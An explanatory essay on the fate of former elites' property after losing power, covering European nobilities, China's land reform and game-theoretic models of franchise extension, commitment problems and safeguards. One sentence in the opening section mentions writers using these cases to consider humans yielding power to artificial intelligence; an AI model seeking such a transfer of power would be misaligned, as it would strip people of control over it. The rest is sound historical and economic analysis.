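# What happens to the property of former ruling classes after they lose political power

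## What a ruling class can lose, and the ways it is lost

A ruling class, or elite, is a minority that holds both political control and a large share of a society's property. The best-known example is the hereditary nobilities of Europe, where for centuries a small number of families owned much of the land, sat in the assemblies and commanded the armies. Most of these nobilities lost political control between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries. What happened to their property varied widely by country.

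In Britain, the landed aristocracy gradually gave up its hold on Parliament through laws that extended the vote between 1832 and 1928 and a 1911 law that cut the powers of the House of Lords. No government seized its estates, and many families stayed rich long after they stopped governing. In France, the revolutionary assemblies abolished noble privileges from 1789 and then confiscated the property of émigrés, people who had left during the Revolution. Many nobles stayed and kept their land, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated those who had lost theirs. In Russia, the Bolshevik government abolished private ownership of land in 1917 and paid the owners nothing. Many nobles fled abroad, and those who stayed had to make a living under a state that discriminated against them for their origins. Some writers now use these cases to consider whether humans could yield power to artificial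 intelligence (AI) and keep what they own.

Control and property usually go together, but a group can have one without the other. The sociologist G. William Domhoff combined them in a definition that The New York Review of Books quoted from *Who Rules America?*. He looked for a group with a disproportionate share of a country's income, its wealth and the seats in its controlling institutions. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters separates wealth from position. He uses "oligarchs" for people whose power rests on concentrated wealth, and told FORO (2025) that many people in elite positions are not oligarchs and that many oligarchs hold no such position. A class that has lost office but kept its money still has lawyers, newspapers and friends in the ministries. Political scientists call this de facto power, meaning influence that rests on money, organization or force rather than legal office.

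### What such a class owns

Land was the main asset of every European nobility. Around 1700, the nobles of Sweden were well under one per cent of the population but held between 33 and 40 per cent of the country's land, according to figures collected in *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017). Land is easy to seize because nobody can hide an estate or carry it over a border, but it keeps yielding rent under almost any regime that leaves the owner in place.

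Legal privileges were a second source of income, and because they depended on the law, a single vote could end them. Swedish nobles paid no tax on the land around a manor or on their tenants' land up to ten kilometres away. They collected church and crown tithes in many southern parishes, and until 1809 only they could hold the 120 highest posts in public service. In France, a lord could own a court of law along with his estate, and a man could buy a public office and own it as property, until the revolutionaries abolished both (Legal History Blog, 2016).

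A ruling class may also hold claims on the state, in the form of government bonds, pensions and stipends. After a change of regime, payment depends on the new government. A family could guard against this by lending to a foreign government, but few lent much this way while their own government was still paying.

Education and connections are harder to see and much harder to take. The Italian theorist Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, pointed out that competitive examinations may be open to everyone in theory, but most people cannot pay for the long preparation and have no relatives to guide them. China later put the value of this kind of inheritance to a severe test. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, used the class labels that officials gave households at the start of the Communist Revolution to trace three generations of rural families. Landlords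 and rich peasants, roughly the top tenth, had owned six times more land per household than everyone else. Afterwards they owned no more than poor peasants. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 then closed secondary schools and universities for years, and kept the children of the old elite out when they reopened.

Those children had no measurable advantage in land or schooling, but by 2010 the grandchildren earned 16 per cent more than people from other families and had completed over 11 per cent more years of school. Alesina and colleagues attribute at least part of this to skills and attitudes learned at home and to kinship networks. Descendants of the old elite worked longer hours, except those whose parents had died early, and the income advantage was larger in counties with strong clans. This is good evidence that families pass down something that land reform cannot take away, though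 a 16 per cent income premium is modest for people whose grandparents had owned several times their neighbours' land.

### How it loses them

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or new ruler, with or without payment. Expropriation without payment is called confiscation, and China's land reform is among the most thorough examples. Confiscation works best on assets that officials can find and count.

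Abolishing a privilege without payment looks similar from the owner's side, but the legislators who do it usually deny that they are taking property. *The Aporias of Property* (Spitz 2020), a review of a book by the historian Rafe Blaufarb, describes how the French assemblies debated the question. They first separated feudal dues, which they held to rest on violence and subjugation, from rents that came from genuine contracts. Tenants would have to buy their way out of the contractual rents, a process called *rachat*. More radical members rejected the distinction, because a farmer who still owed rent to a lord while saving for the *rachat* was in practice still living under the old order. They wanted to cancel both dues and rents without compensation. The jurist Guy-Jean-Baptiste Target had already stated the principle in August 1789 that power over other men "cannot be a property". On that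 principle, the lord is owed no compensation, because he never owned what he lost.

A ruling class can lose a privilege without losing money. In Sweden, laws of 1789 and 1809 allowed commoners to buy the tax-exempt land that only nobles could previously own. Nobles in parliament were divided over the change, and some had seen that more buyers would mean a higher price. By 1850 nobles had sold about half of this land to commoners, while buying a good deal of other land. They also continued to fill most of the higher offices after their legal monopoly on them ended.

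Under compulsory purchase, the owner must sell but the state pays. The French Civil Code of 1804 allowed it only for public utility and for "a reasonable and prior compensation". The word "prior" protects the owner more than "reasonable" does, because he has the money before he gives up the land. The requirement of a public purpose is a weaker restraint. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a narrow majority of the US Supreme Court accepted general economic development as a sufficient reason to take private property. The form of payment also matters a great deal, because an owner who receives government bonds has exchanged his land for a claim on the state that took it.

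Taxation reduces fortunes more slowly. In The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), Winters describes how the rich gave up their private armies in exchange for the modern state's legal protection of their property, and how the threat to their fortunes then moved from seizure to taxes. His example of how they fought back is the early US income tax. Congress raised the top rate from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and by 1921 the rich were filing, on average, only 19 per cent as many returns as in 1916. Congress cut the rates in 1921, 1924 and 1926. Winters puts the missing returns down to avoidance and evasion, though the sharp recession of 1920–21 must account for some of them. Either way, the official tax rate is a poor guide to what a class actually lost. The same is true of inheritance taxes. A 40 per cent tax that falls once every thirty years costs a family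 about 1.7 per cent of its fortune a year, so a fortune that earns more than that, after the family's spending, will still grow.

Inflation reduces the real value of fixed claims, such as bonds, far more than that of most other property. If prices rise by 20 per cent a year for ten years, a fixed bond payment of 100 ends up buying what 16 bought at the start. A landlord who can raise his rents loses little over the same decade. Governments with large debts have an obvious reason to let this happen, because it shrinks the real value of what they owe without formal expropriation.

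Finally, an asset can simply become less valuable. In the second half of the nineteenth century, cheap grain from the Americas reached Britain. The price of wheat relative to meat, dairy produce and other pastoral goods fell by about 15 per cent between 1846 and 1871, and by a further 26 per cent by 1901. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) compares more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. Property values in parishes with and without good wheat land had followed the same trend before the grain arrived, but by 1901 they had dropped 24 per cent in the wheat parishes relative to the others. That figure is a difference between parishes, not the average landlord's loss. In the paper's model of the shock, rents fell by up to 10 per cent in the best wheat country and rose by up to 10 per cent in the best grazing country. Politics contributed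 to the decline, since Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, the old restrictions on imported grain, in 1846.

### Absolute and relative wealth

Absolute wealth is what a fortune can buy, and relative wealth is its size compared with the economy or other fortunes. The two can move in opposite directions for a very long time.

If a fortune grows by 3 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent, then after 50 years the fortune is about 4.4 times its original size and the economy about 117 times. The fortune's share of the economy has fallen to about 4 per cent of what it was. A family that once owned 1 per cent of everything now owns less than 0.04 per cent, even though it is more than four times richer. At these growth rates, the share halves roughly every ten and a half years, whatever its initial size.

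No nineteenth-century European economy grew at close to 10 per cent a year. If the economy grew at 2 per cent and the family's fortune at 1 per cent, the family would keep about 61 per cent of its original share after 50 years. The calculation also assumes that the fortune is not divided among several heirs. Landed wealth followed a similar pattern in Belgium, where land fell from 60 per cent of national wealth in 1846 to 20 per cent in 1913, even though land prices rose fast. Belgian nobles remained part of the economic elite throughout.

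Absolute wealth determines a family's comfort, but its political influence depends more on how its wealth compares with that of its rivals, because they can also hire lawyers and finance candidates. Winters quotes the English theorist James Harrington, who argued in the 1650s that unequal estates are bound to produce unequal power. If that is right, an old elite may grow richer every decade while losing the de facto power it has used to protect its property.

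### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose a ruling elite could trade its power for a guarantee of its wealth. The elite would first hand over power, and the new rulers would then keep their promise.

In an invented example, a country produces 100 a year under the elite's rule, of which the elite gets 40 and everyone else 60. With a freer government it would produce 130. The majority offers the elite 50 a year to step down, which would leave 80 for itself, so both would gain. But once the majority holds the government, it can keep some or all of the 50, and it will be tempted to if nothing would punish it for doing so. The elite can foresee this, so it refuses, and the extra 30 is never produced.

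This is a commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking its promise. The majority may intend to pay when it makes the offer, but ten years later, under leaders who never signed anything, it may find better uses for the money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), on the prize awarded to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, stresses that the problem runs both ways, because a ruling elite that promises reform but keeps its power can go back on its word just as easily.

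The conceding side is the party that gives up power and must then rely on the other's promise. It needs a safeguard, meaning any arrangement that makes it costly or impossible for the new rulers to take its property. In the example, a safeguard that cost the majority more than 50 a year to break would save the bargain. The example leaves out fear of revolution, which can make an elite give up power even when it expects to be cheated.

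### The families that are still visible

The dukes who still own large estates are poor evidence of how often former ruling families keep their property, because these families are visible today as a result of having kept theirs. If 1,000 families were rich in 1800 and 50 of them are rich today, only one in twenty kept its fortune. A writer who starts from the 50 will find that all of them did, and will miss the families that sold their property, emigrated or died out.

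The remedy is to start from a list of the whole class and count everyone on it. This is unusually easy in Sweden, because its House of Nobility has registered every noble family since 1626 and the courts drew up an inventory of almost every noble's possessions at death. Bengtsson and colleagues sampled more than 200 of these inventories for each of four years. In 1750 the average noble was 60 times richer than the average person, and 90 per cent of nobles were above that average. By 1900 some nobles still had the biggest fortunes in Sweden, but a large minority were no richer than the average Swede, so the great landowners would be a misleading guide to the rest of the class. The samples compare nobles at different dates and do not follow particular families, so they cannot be used to identify which families declined.

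Titles can also hide wealth. An earlier historian, Elmroth, concluded that Swedish nobles had fallen into the middle class by 1900, based on the titles they used. Bengtsson and colleagues object that a very rich landowner might go by "captain" for fifty years after serving briefly in the army.

The Chinese study also looked at the whole class. Among all the grandchildren of the old rural elite, 14.5 per cent were in the top tenth of incomes, compared with the 10 per cent expected if ancestry made no difference. Successes such as Huang Guangyu, a landlord's grandson who collected trash as a child and became one of the richest men in China, can make this advantage seem larger than it is.

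## Why elites give the vote to people who may tax them

An elite that gives poorer people the vote can expect them to vote for redistribution. Anyone with a below-average income gains from a tax that takes the same share of every income and returns the money in equal amounts to everyone, and in an unequal country most incomes are below the average. Yet between 1832 and 1928 the British Parliament, which landowners dominated at the start, passed a series of laws that gave more people the vote. Most other Western countries passed similar laws in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

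The best-known explanation is that elites feared revolution and had no better way to prevent it. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models this as a game between a rich elite and a poor majority.

In this game, the elite offers to share its income while keeping power, but the poor do not believe that the payments will continue once the danger has passed. The vote removes this doubt because it lets the poor set taxes themselves. They promise nothing in return, and the elite knows when it concedes that they will tax as heavily as they usefully can from the first year.

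### Sharing income or sharing power

In the model, everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, equipment and skills together. Each rich person owns more of it than each poor person, and the elite begins with all the political power. Every year then follows the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolution is feasible this year.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it keeps power, it sets the tax rate.
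3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they do not, and they have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. Everyone puts their capital to work and receives their income.

Each year, a revolution is feasible with probability q, whatever happened the year before. A feasible revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the country's capital. The poor divide the rest, and the rich get nothing. In other years a revolution would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. A low q represents a country where the poor are badly organized and can rise only occasionally.

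In a dangerous year the elite can tax itself and hand out the money, or it can give up power. It prefers to pay, because it can set the tax back to zero in a safe year, when nothing forces it to share. The poor foresee this, and if dangerous years are rare, a generous payment now does not make up for the many years without one. The vote is a stronger concession because, by assumption, nobody can take it back.

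The state can raise taxes only so far before owners move their capital out of its reach. A unit of capital produces A in the market, where the state can tax it, and a smaller amount B at home or in the informal economy, where the state cannot. An owner who faces a tax rate t keeps (1 − t)A by staying in the market, and withdraws once that falls below B. The highest rate that still raises money is therefore (A − B)/A.

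A poor person has to compare three possible futures. Let λ be the share of people who are poor, β the weight that people give to next year's income relative to this year's, h the capital of one poor person, H the average capital per person, and μ the fraction of capital that survives a revolution. The value of each future, counting all later income at a discount, is:

- revolution: μAH / [λ(1 − β)]
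- the highest possible transfers in every dangerous year: [Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h)] / (1 − β)
- democracy: [Bh + (A − B)H] / (1 − β)

The formula for transfers is the formula for democracy minus a term for the payments the poor miss in safe years. That term shrinks as q rises.

Suppose 80 per cent of people are poor, and each poor person owns 1 unit of capital and each rich person 6, so the average is 2. Let A be 1, B be 0.7 and β be 0.9, so that an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. A revolution leaves 48 per cent of the capital intact and is feasible one year in ten. The tax ceiling is then 30 per cent. The table gives the values for this case and for one in which B is zero and the ceiling is 100 per cent.

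| Outcome | Poor person, 30% ceiling | Rich person, 30% ceiling | Poor person, 100% ceiling | Rich person, 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession, no revolution | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Highest transfers in dangerous years only | 10.57 | 57.72 | 11.9 | 52.4 |
| Democracy | 13 | 48 | 20 | 20 |
| Revolution | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With the 30 per cent ceiling, the best temporary transfers add 0.3 to a poor person's income this year, and the prospect of the same payment in one future year out of ten adds another 0.27. The total of 10.57 is well short of the 12 the poor would get from a revolution, so they would revolt. The rich would rather pay the transfers and keep 57.72, but they cannot convince the poor that they would also pay in the safe years. So they extend the vote and keep 48, four-fifths of what they had.

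If the tax ceiling is 100 per cent, the majority taxes away all income and divides it equally, leaving everyone with 20. A rich person loses two-thirds of what they had but concedes anyway, because the alternative is to be left with nothing. This decision doesn't depend on trust, so if real elites reasoned roughly this way, their extending the vote is weak evidence that they thought their property was safe.

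Even the 20 depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that taxes and payments can't be aimed at particular people. Under that assumption, a rich person who pays everything in tax still gets an average income back. A majority that could confiscate from the rich alone, and exclude them from the distribution, could leave them with nothing, making an election as dangerous to them as a revolution.

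A safeguard for elite property can be too strong for the elite's own good, because it also reduces what the elite can offer the poor. If the highest workable tax in the example fell below 20 per cent, democracy would be worth less than 12 to a poor person, and the poor would revolt even after getting the vote.

The elite's decision to concede also depends on the size of its fortunes. If each rich person owned 4 units of capital instead of 6, a revolution would be worth only 9.6 to a poor person, less than the 10 they already have, so the elite would concede nothing.

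### Why a stronger opposition may get less

When the poor can threaten the elite often, the elite has to pay them often, so its promise of transfers becomes believable. In the example, temporary transfers become worth as much to the poor as a revolution when q reaches about 0.63, a threshold Acemoglu and Robinson call q*. In their original Proposition 1, the elite extends the vote the first time a revolution is feasible if q is below q*, but keeps power and pays whenever it has to if q is above q*. A population that could revolt in two years out of three would therefore never get the vote.

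Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain Germany. It had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, and its rulers built a welfare state while keeping power. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. Germany doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because all men over 25 could vote after 1870, although the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

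An elite that keeps power in this way may have to give up property instead. Acemoglu and Robinson point to South Korea, which redistributed 50 per cent of its farmland under a 1949 reform, and to Taiwan, which redistributed about 25 per cent between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared that Communism would spread from China, and neither country became a democracy until much later. In Taiwan, however, the government had come from the mainland, and most of the land it redistributed belonged to other people.

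The two economists revised the proposition in 2018, in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. The original reasoning compares two options for the elite, making transfers in every dangerous year or granting the vote in the first one. It overlooks a third, in which the elite pays the highest transfer this year and lets the poor expect the vote the next time they threaten. In the example, at a q of 0.1, this offer is worth 11.72 to a poor person, less than the 12 that a revolution is worth, so the original conclusion holds. Once q exceeds about 0.145, the offer is worth more than 12, and the elite would do better to wait, although under the original proposition it would grant the vote at once.

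When q is between 0.145 and 0.63, neither simple policy is stable. If the poor expect to get the vote next time, the elite prefers to delay, but if the poor expect more delay, they revolt. In the remaining equilibrium, neither side can be sure what the other will do. With the same numbers and a q of 0.3, the elite extends the vote in about a third of dangerous years and offers transfers in the others, and about 4 per cent of those offers end in revolution. Instead of switching sharply at q*, the chance that a given threat will win the vote declines gradually as q rises. The elite may also lose everything by trying to wait, which never happens in the original equilibrium.

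Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2020), in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice*, replied to the correction. As their title indicates, they treat democratization as a matter of degree. They had already worked out a model of this kind in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017), a study of imperial Russia. In that model the elite can give the majority any probability ρ of deciding policy in a given year. If a revolution destroys a fraction κ of the country's income, the elite chooses

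ρ = 1 − κ / [β(1 − q)]

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. With β at 0.9 and κ at 0.4, the majority decides policy about 51 per cent of the time when q is 0.1, 37 per cent when it is 0.3 and 11 per cent when it is 0.5. Above about 0.56 it gets no say at all.

In this version, the elite gives the poor just enough power to make acceptance as good for them as revolution. A concession next time is then worth only as much to the poor as a revolution next time, so it gives them no reason to wait, and the gap in the original argument does not arise. The original prediction still holds, but as a matter of degree, with the poor receiving less power the more often they can threaten revolution.

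Both versions assume that each side reacts only to present conditions, so a reputation for keeping promises cannot help the elite. When Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption, temporary transfers can prevent a revolution at somewhat lower values of q, but if threats are rare enough, extending the vote is still the only way to prevent one.

### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The first evidence from Britain is that reform followed unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson list the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, the Spa Fields riots of 1816, the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing riots of 1830, all in the two decades before the first Reform Act. The second Act followed in 1867, after an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866. In the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons was not interested, which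 supports the theory about as well as the passage of the two Acts does.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The Chartists organized mass campaigns for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s and did not get it. The Act of 1832 is an odd example of the mechanism, because it raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson concede in a footnote that in their model a reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a commitment, but they suggest that a version with a middle class could accommodate gradual reform. On that reading, the Act satisfied the people best able to lead a revolt and gave the poor almost nothing.

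"Why did the West extend the franchise?" also quotes the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was to "prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misinterprets Grey's statements, and finds errors in its presentation of the evidence. The paper takes the quotation, which has two gaps in it, from a later historian. Even if the paper's reading were right, Grey's words could not settle whether he expected a revolution, because a politician who wanted to frighten reluctant colleagues into supporting a bill would have had reason to talk of one either way.

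In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck looked for better evidence in the Swing riots, a wave of protests by farm labourers. They compared the number of riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency with its results in the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform. Only the minority who already had the vote could take part in that election, so this is fairly direct evidence that unrest influenced the people whose power was at stake.

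However, it does not test the most distinctive part of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, its claim about the frequency of unrest. Dower and colleagues point out that unrest makes many responses more likely, including repression, redistribution and reform. Almost any theory in which elites fear the crowd predicts reform during riots. Testing the claim about frequency requires a record of how often people had rebelled in the years before the reform.

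The cost to the British elite is also hard to judge from national figures. Taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent in 1927, but the First World War would have raised them under any government. Income inequality in England and Wales fell steeply between 1871 and 1901, but Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this partly to growth in the number of skilled workers.

### Peasant seats in Russia

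In 1864, three years after he freed the serfs, Tsar Alexander II of Russia created elected district assemblies called *zemstva*, which could levy taxes and spend the money on schools and health care. Landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities each elected a fixed number of members, which the central government set separately for each district. On average, peasants received about 40 per cent of the seats.

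Dower and colleagues compared peasants' share of the seats in 365 districts with the frequency of unrest from 1851 to 1863. They measured that frequency as the share of those years in which a Soviet-era chronicle records any peasant disturbance. Peasants received a smaller share of the seats where they had rebelled more often. In the main estimate, they received 48.3 per cent of the seats in a district at the 25th percentile of unrest and 38.5 per cent in an otherwise similar district at the 75th.

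Individual districts fit the pattern. In Solikamsk, which had a history of large peasant protests, officials gave the landed gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two quiet districts of Kazan province, with similar numbers of eligible nobles, they let the peasants dominate.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple comparison, adjusted for population, soil and distance from Moscow, shows a difference of only about one percentage point. The larger figure comes from an instrumental-variables estimate, which uses only the variation in unrest that was correlated with the share of serfs in the population. Dower and colleagues prefer this estimate because the chronicle misses many disturbances and includes some trivial ones, errors that can hide a real relationship.

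The method works only if serfdom affected peasant seats through unrest alone. This is doubtful because peasants tended to hold less land where serfdom was common, and the rules tied seats to property. Dower and colleagues adjusted for official norms on the size of peasant holdings and found much the same result. An estimate that uses religious divisions in place of serfdom gives an effect in the same direction but is far less precise.

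Their second test goes against the theory. If elites use representation to make a promise of redistribution believable, unrest should increase redistribution more where there is no representation, because payments are the only way to keep the peace there. Dower and colleagues counted the rural schools that opened between 1860 and 1880 in 488 districts, 123 of which had no *zemstvo*, and found the reverse. In districts without a *zemstvo*, one more year of unrest in ten was associated with about 0.09 fewer new schools per thousand rural people, compared with an average increase of 0.27. In districts with a *zemstvo*, the drop was only about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

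The result makes it hard to believe that Russian officials gave restless peasants fewer seats because they were already buying them off, although Dower and colleagues had to estimate total spending from schools, which are only one form of redistribution. They think it more likely that officials were afraid to let rebellious peasants control local government. The interior minister, Petr Valuev, wanted to keep "communists and men of low morality" out of the assemblies. Another possibility is that the central state, which paid for most of the troops, gave local nobles more power in restless districts so that they would keep order themselves.

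The *zemstva* also transferred only limited power. Peasants held an absolute majority of seats in only eight of the 365 districts, and the tsar kept control of the national government. Earlier work by Steven Nafziger, one of the four researchers, did find that nobles faced higher taxes where peasants had more seats. But none of this shows how a landed class behaves when it is about to lose control altogether.

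### Reasons to share power without a threat

Acemoglu and Robinson consider the threat of revolution the main reason that poorer men in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden got the vote. They accept that three other causes contributed to franchise extension, especially to votes for women: the elite's values changed, rival factions within the elite looked for new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform to shift the balance of power.

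Competition within the elite is hard to separate from fear of unrest as a motive for extending the vote. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 came from a Conservative government that wanted to pass some kind of reform bill quickly. Popular agitation helps explain the hurry, but a party that passes such a bill can also hope for the new voters' gratitude. If that hope was a strong motive, part of the elite expected to gain from reform, and it is misleading to treat the elite as a single group weighing one loss against another.

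Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico developed a version of this idea in which the elite benefits from better government. In this version, according to *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003), two candidates compete for votes, and when there are few voters, they divide spending poorly between private favours and public goods.

Suppose a government has 100 to spend and ten people can vote. It can build a water system worth 12 to each voter, or it can hand out money. A candidate who needs six votes can promise six people nearly 17 each, which is more than the water system is worth to them, so the ten voters receive an average of 10. With a thousand voters, the same 100 would give 501 people only about 0.2 each, so the candidate who promises the water system wins. The original ten now get 12 each, so they are better off despite losing nearly all their influence over elections, provided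 that the new voters do not tax them heavily.

*Political exchange and the voting franchise*, published in Constitutional Political Economy, also focuses on public goods, but treats the vote as something the elite trades. The elite wants a good that everyone will consume together, and offers political rights to the people whose cooperation it needs. This trade could leave both sides richer, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the elite gives up a fifth or more of its fortune to avoid losing the rest.

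Jack and Lagunoff try to explain why most elites extended the vote gradually. In their figures, about 2 per cent of the British population could vote in 1830, 3.5 per cent after the Act of 1832, 7.7 per cent after 1867 and 15 per cent after 1884. In their model, the median voter, the one in the middle of the current electorate, chooses the next period's median voter. He hands control to someone slightly poorer only if he benefits from how other people respond, who might work harder, save more or stay away from a riot. The size of each extension depends on the size of that benefit.

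In this model, the elite can therefore extend the vote a little at a time, which it cannot do in Acemoglu and Robinson's. But it does not control where the process ends, because each new group of voters can extend the vote again for its own reasons. The model fits the British record better than a single leap to democracy does. However, either fear of revolt or rivalry within the elite can produce gradual extensions in the model, so the gradual pattern does not show which was at work.

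These accounts all treat democracy as something that rulers choose. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman 2020) lists several such theories, including one in which elites share power so that citizens will fight foreign attackers, but its title suggests a different explanation. A ruler who calls an election expecting to win has not weighed democracy against revolution. If he miscalculates and loses power, the old elite has had no reason to bargain over its property beforehand.

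An elite may also extend property rights while keeping political control to itself. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry, 2024) begins with a small elite that can seize what everyone else produces. Other people expect this and do not invest, so there is little to seize. The elite cannot commit to stop seizing, but it can admit more people to the group whose members have secure property and share in what the group seizes.

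When an elite of E members seizes property, each member gets 1/E of every unit, so each new member reduces the others' share. If the elite spends the unit on a public good instead, each member gets a benefit G, however many members there are. Suppose G is 0.02. An elite of 30 prefers to seize, because 1/30 is about 0.033. After it admits 20 more people, seizure also yields 0.02 per member, and the elite is willing to provide the public good. The people still outside can now invest, even without legal protection, because those in power no longer gain by robbing them.

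Langtry's example is China after 1978, where the Communist Party let farmers and rural businesses keep more of what they earned, spent heavily on infrastructure and never extended the vote. The model assumes that the elite cannot revoke a property right after granting it, which leaves out much of the risk owners face under such a government. Langtry thinks the model fits developing countries after the Second World War better than it fits nineteenth-century Europe.

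## What can stop a new majority from taking the old elite's property

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, the poor promise nothing when they receive the vote. In practice, new rulers often promise the old owners, in a speech or a constitution, that they can keep most of their property, but this gives them little protection without a safeguard.

In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) argued that a government deciding whether to let its opponents organize and compete for power weighs what it could lose if they win against the money and force needed to suppress them. The more the second exceeds the first, the better the chances for open competition. Opponents are more secure when they are hard to suppress, and the government is more secure when it has little to lose by tolerating them.

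After a transfer of power, the old elite is the opposition. Dahl was writing about political rights, but his reasoning also applies to estates and factories. A new majority will probably leave a landowner alone if seizing the land would ruin the harvest or provoke the army, or if the landowner poses no danger to it. An elite that spends its rents on plots against the government becomes more dangerous to tolerate, which makes its property less secure.

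### Why an elite may fight while it still can

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) studies the commitment problem between states. War is wasteful, so both sides would always prefer some settlement to it. They may still fail to reach one if power is shifting between them, because the rising state will gain by asking for more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack now, even if it understands its rival perfectly and expects no attack later, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

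Fearon's example of a dangerous concession is Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded a few tiny islands near Leningrad, and the Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use them to press for more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. An elite that hands over the government or the army faces a similar problem, because it gives up the means of defending everything else.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition explains preventive wars, coups and some failed transitions to democracy. Bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the two sides together would lose by fighting.

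Suppose a country's wealth is 100 and a civil war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 80. The elite has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 56 to it. If it gives up the army, its chance in any later war falls to 40 per cent. The new rulers could then expect to win 48 by force, so they would have no reason to keep to a settlement that gave them less. The elite could count on keeping 52 at most, so it fights now. If its chance fell only to 50 per cent, the new rulers could expect 40 from a war, and the elite would concede because it could keep up to 60. Provided that both sides care mainly about the long run, the elite fights if giving up the army would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

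An elite might therefore give up in small steps what it would never surrender all at once. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly and the two sides never fight. But each new demand leaves the conceding side with no more than it could get by fighting from its weakened position, so it can lose a great deal without ever facing a demand worth fighting over.

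A new majority may also have a reason to limit its own power. Fearon points out that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new power. Similarly, a majority that wants a peaceful transfer may accept restraints it would rather not have.

### How much risk of betrayal an elite will accept

Suppose an elite owns property worth 100 and expects to keep 70, on average, if it resists. If it concedes, it keeps 90 when the new rulers honour their promise and nothing when they break it. If the chance that they break it is p, an elite that concedes keeps 90(1 − p) on average, which is more than 70 only if p is below about 22 per cent.

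Now suppose that resistance would save only 20. Conceding is then the better choice as long as the chance of betrayal is below about 78 per cent, so this elite will hand power to people who will more likely than not rob it. In general, the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − R / K

where R is what the elite expects to save by resisting and K is what it keeps if the promise holds.

The claim that elites give up power only when their property is safe is therefore roughly right, but only for strong elites. Desperate elites get the worst terms because they will give in without a safeguard, which leaves the new rulers little reason to offer one.

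These percentages cover the whole future. A 1 per cent annual risk of betrayal accumulates to 22 per cent over 25 years, and that is the most the strong elite will accept if we ignore the income it receives in the meantime. The desperate elite could accept almost 6 per cent a year over the same period. A strong elite therefore needs a safeguard that will still work after the people who made the promise have retired.

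### Property that can leave or hide

Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that owners have less to fear from voters when they can move their assets abroad. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, mobile capital lowers the tax ceiling, so a majority that understands this will keep taxes moderate even if it has made no promise to. Landowners can't move their land, so they have more reason than bankers to resist democracy.

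Hiding property can work even after a court has ruled against the owner. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) describes how South Korea's supreme court ordered Chun Doo-hwan, the country's last military dictator, to repay about $200 million in bribes. Twenty years later he had returned a quarter of it and was living in a mansion in Seoul. Prosecutors had found some of his money in apple boxes in a cement warehouse.

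Governments can, however, restrict the movement of capital, as democracies in the developed world did after the Second World War. Albertus and Menaldo note that the top income tax rates in Britain and the United States exceeded 90 per cent in that period. Those rates have since fallen by more than 50 percentage points, while capital has become freer to move. The timing fits Boix's argument, although wartime debts and changes in political opinion also affected tax rates.

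Some property, such as mines and farmland, cannot be moved abroad. After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, leading a coalition that included socialists and communists, his government took the copper mines of two North American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, without compensation. According to Albertus and Menaldo, it also expropriated 60 per cent of Chile's agricultural land and nationalized more than 150 firms, including the banks.

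Money held abroad makes an elite safer, but not necessarily more willing to concede. Suppose the strong elite has a 70 per cent chance of keeping all of its 100 by resisting and otherwise loses everything. If it moves 30 abroad, it keeps that 30 whether it resists and loses or concedes and is betrayed. The expected value of resisting rises from 70 to 79, and the highest risk of betrayal the elite will accept falls from 22 to 18 per cent. A safeguard makes concession more attractive only if it protects an elite that concedes more than one that fights and loses.

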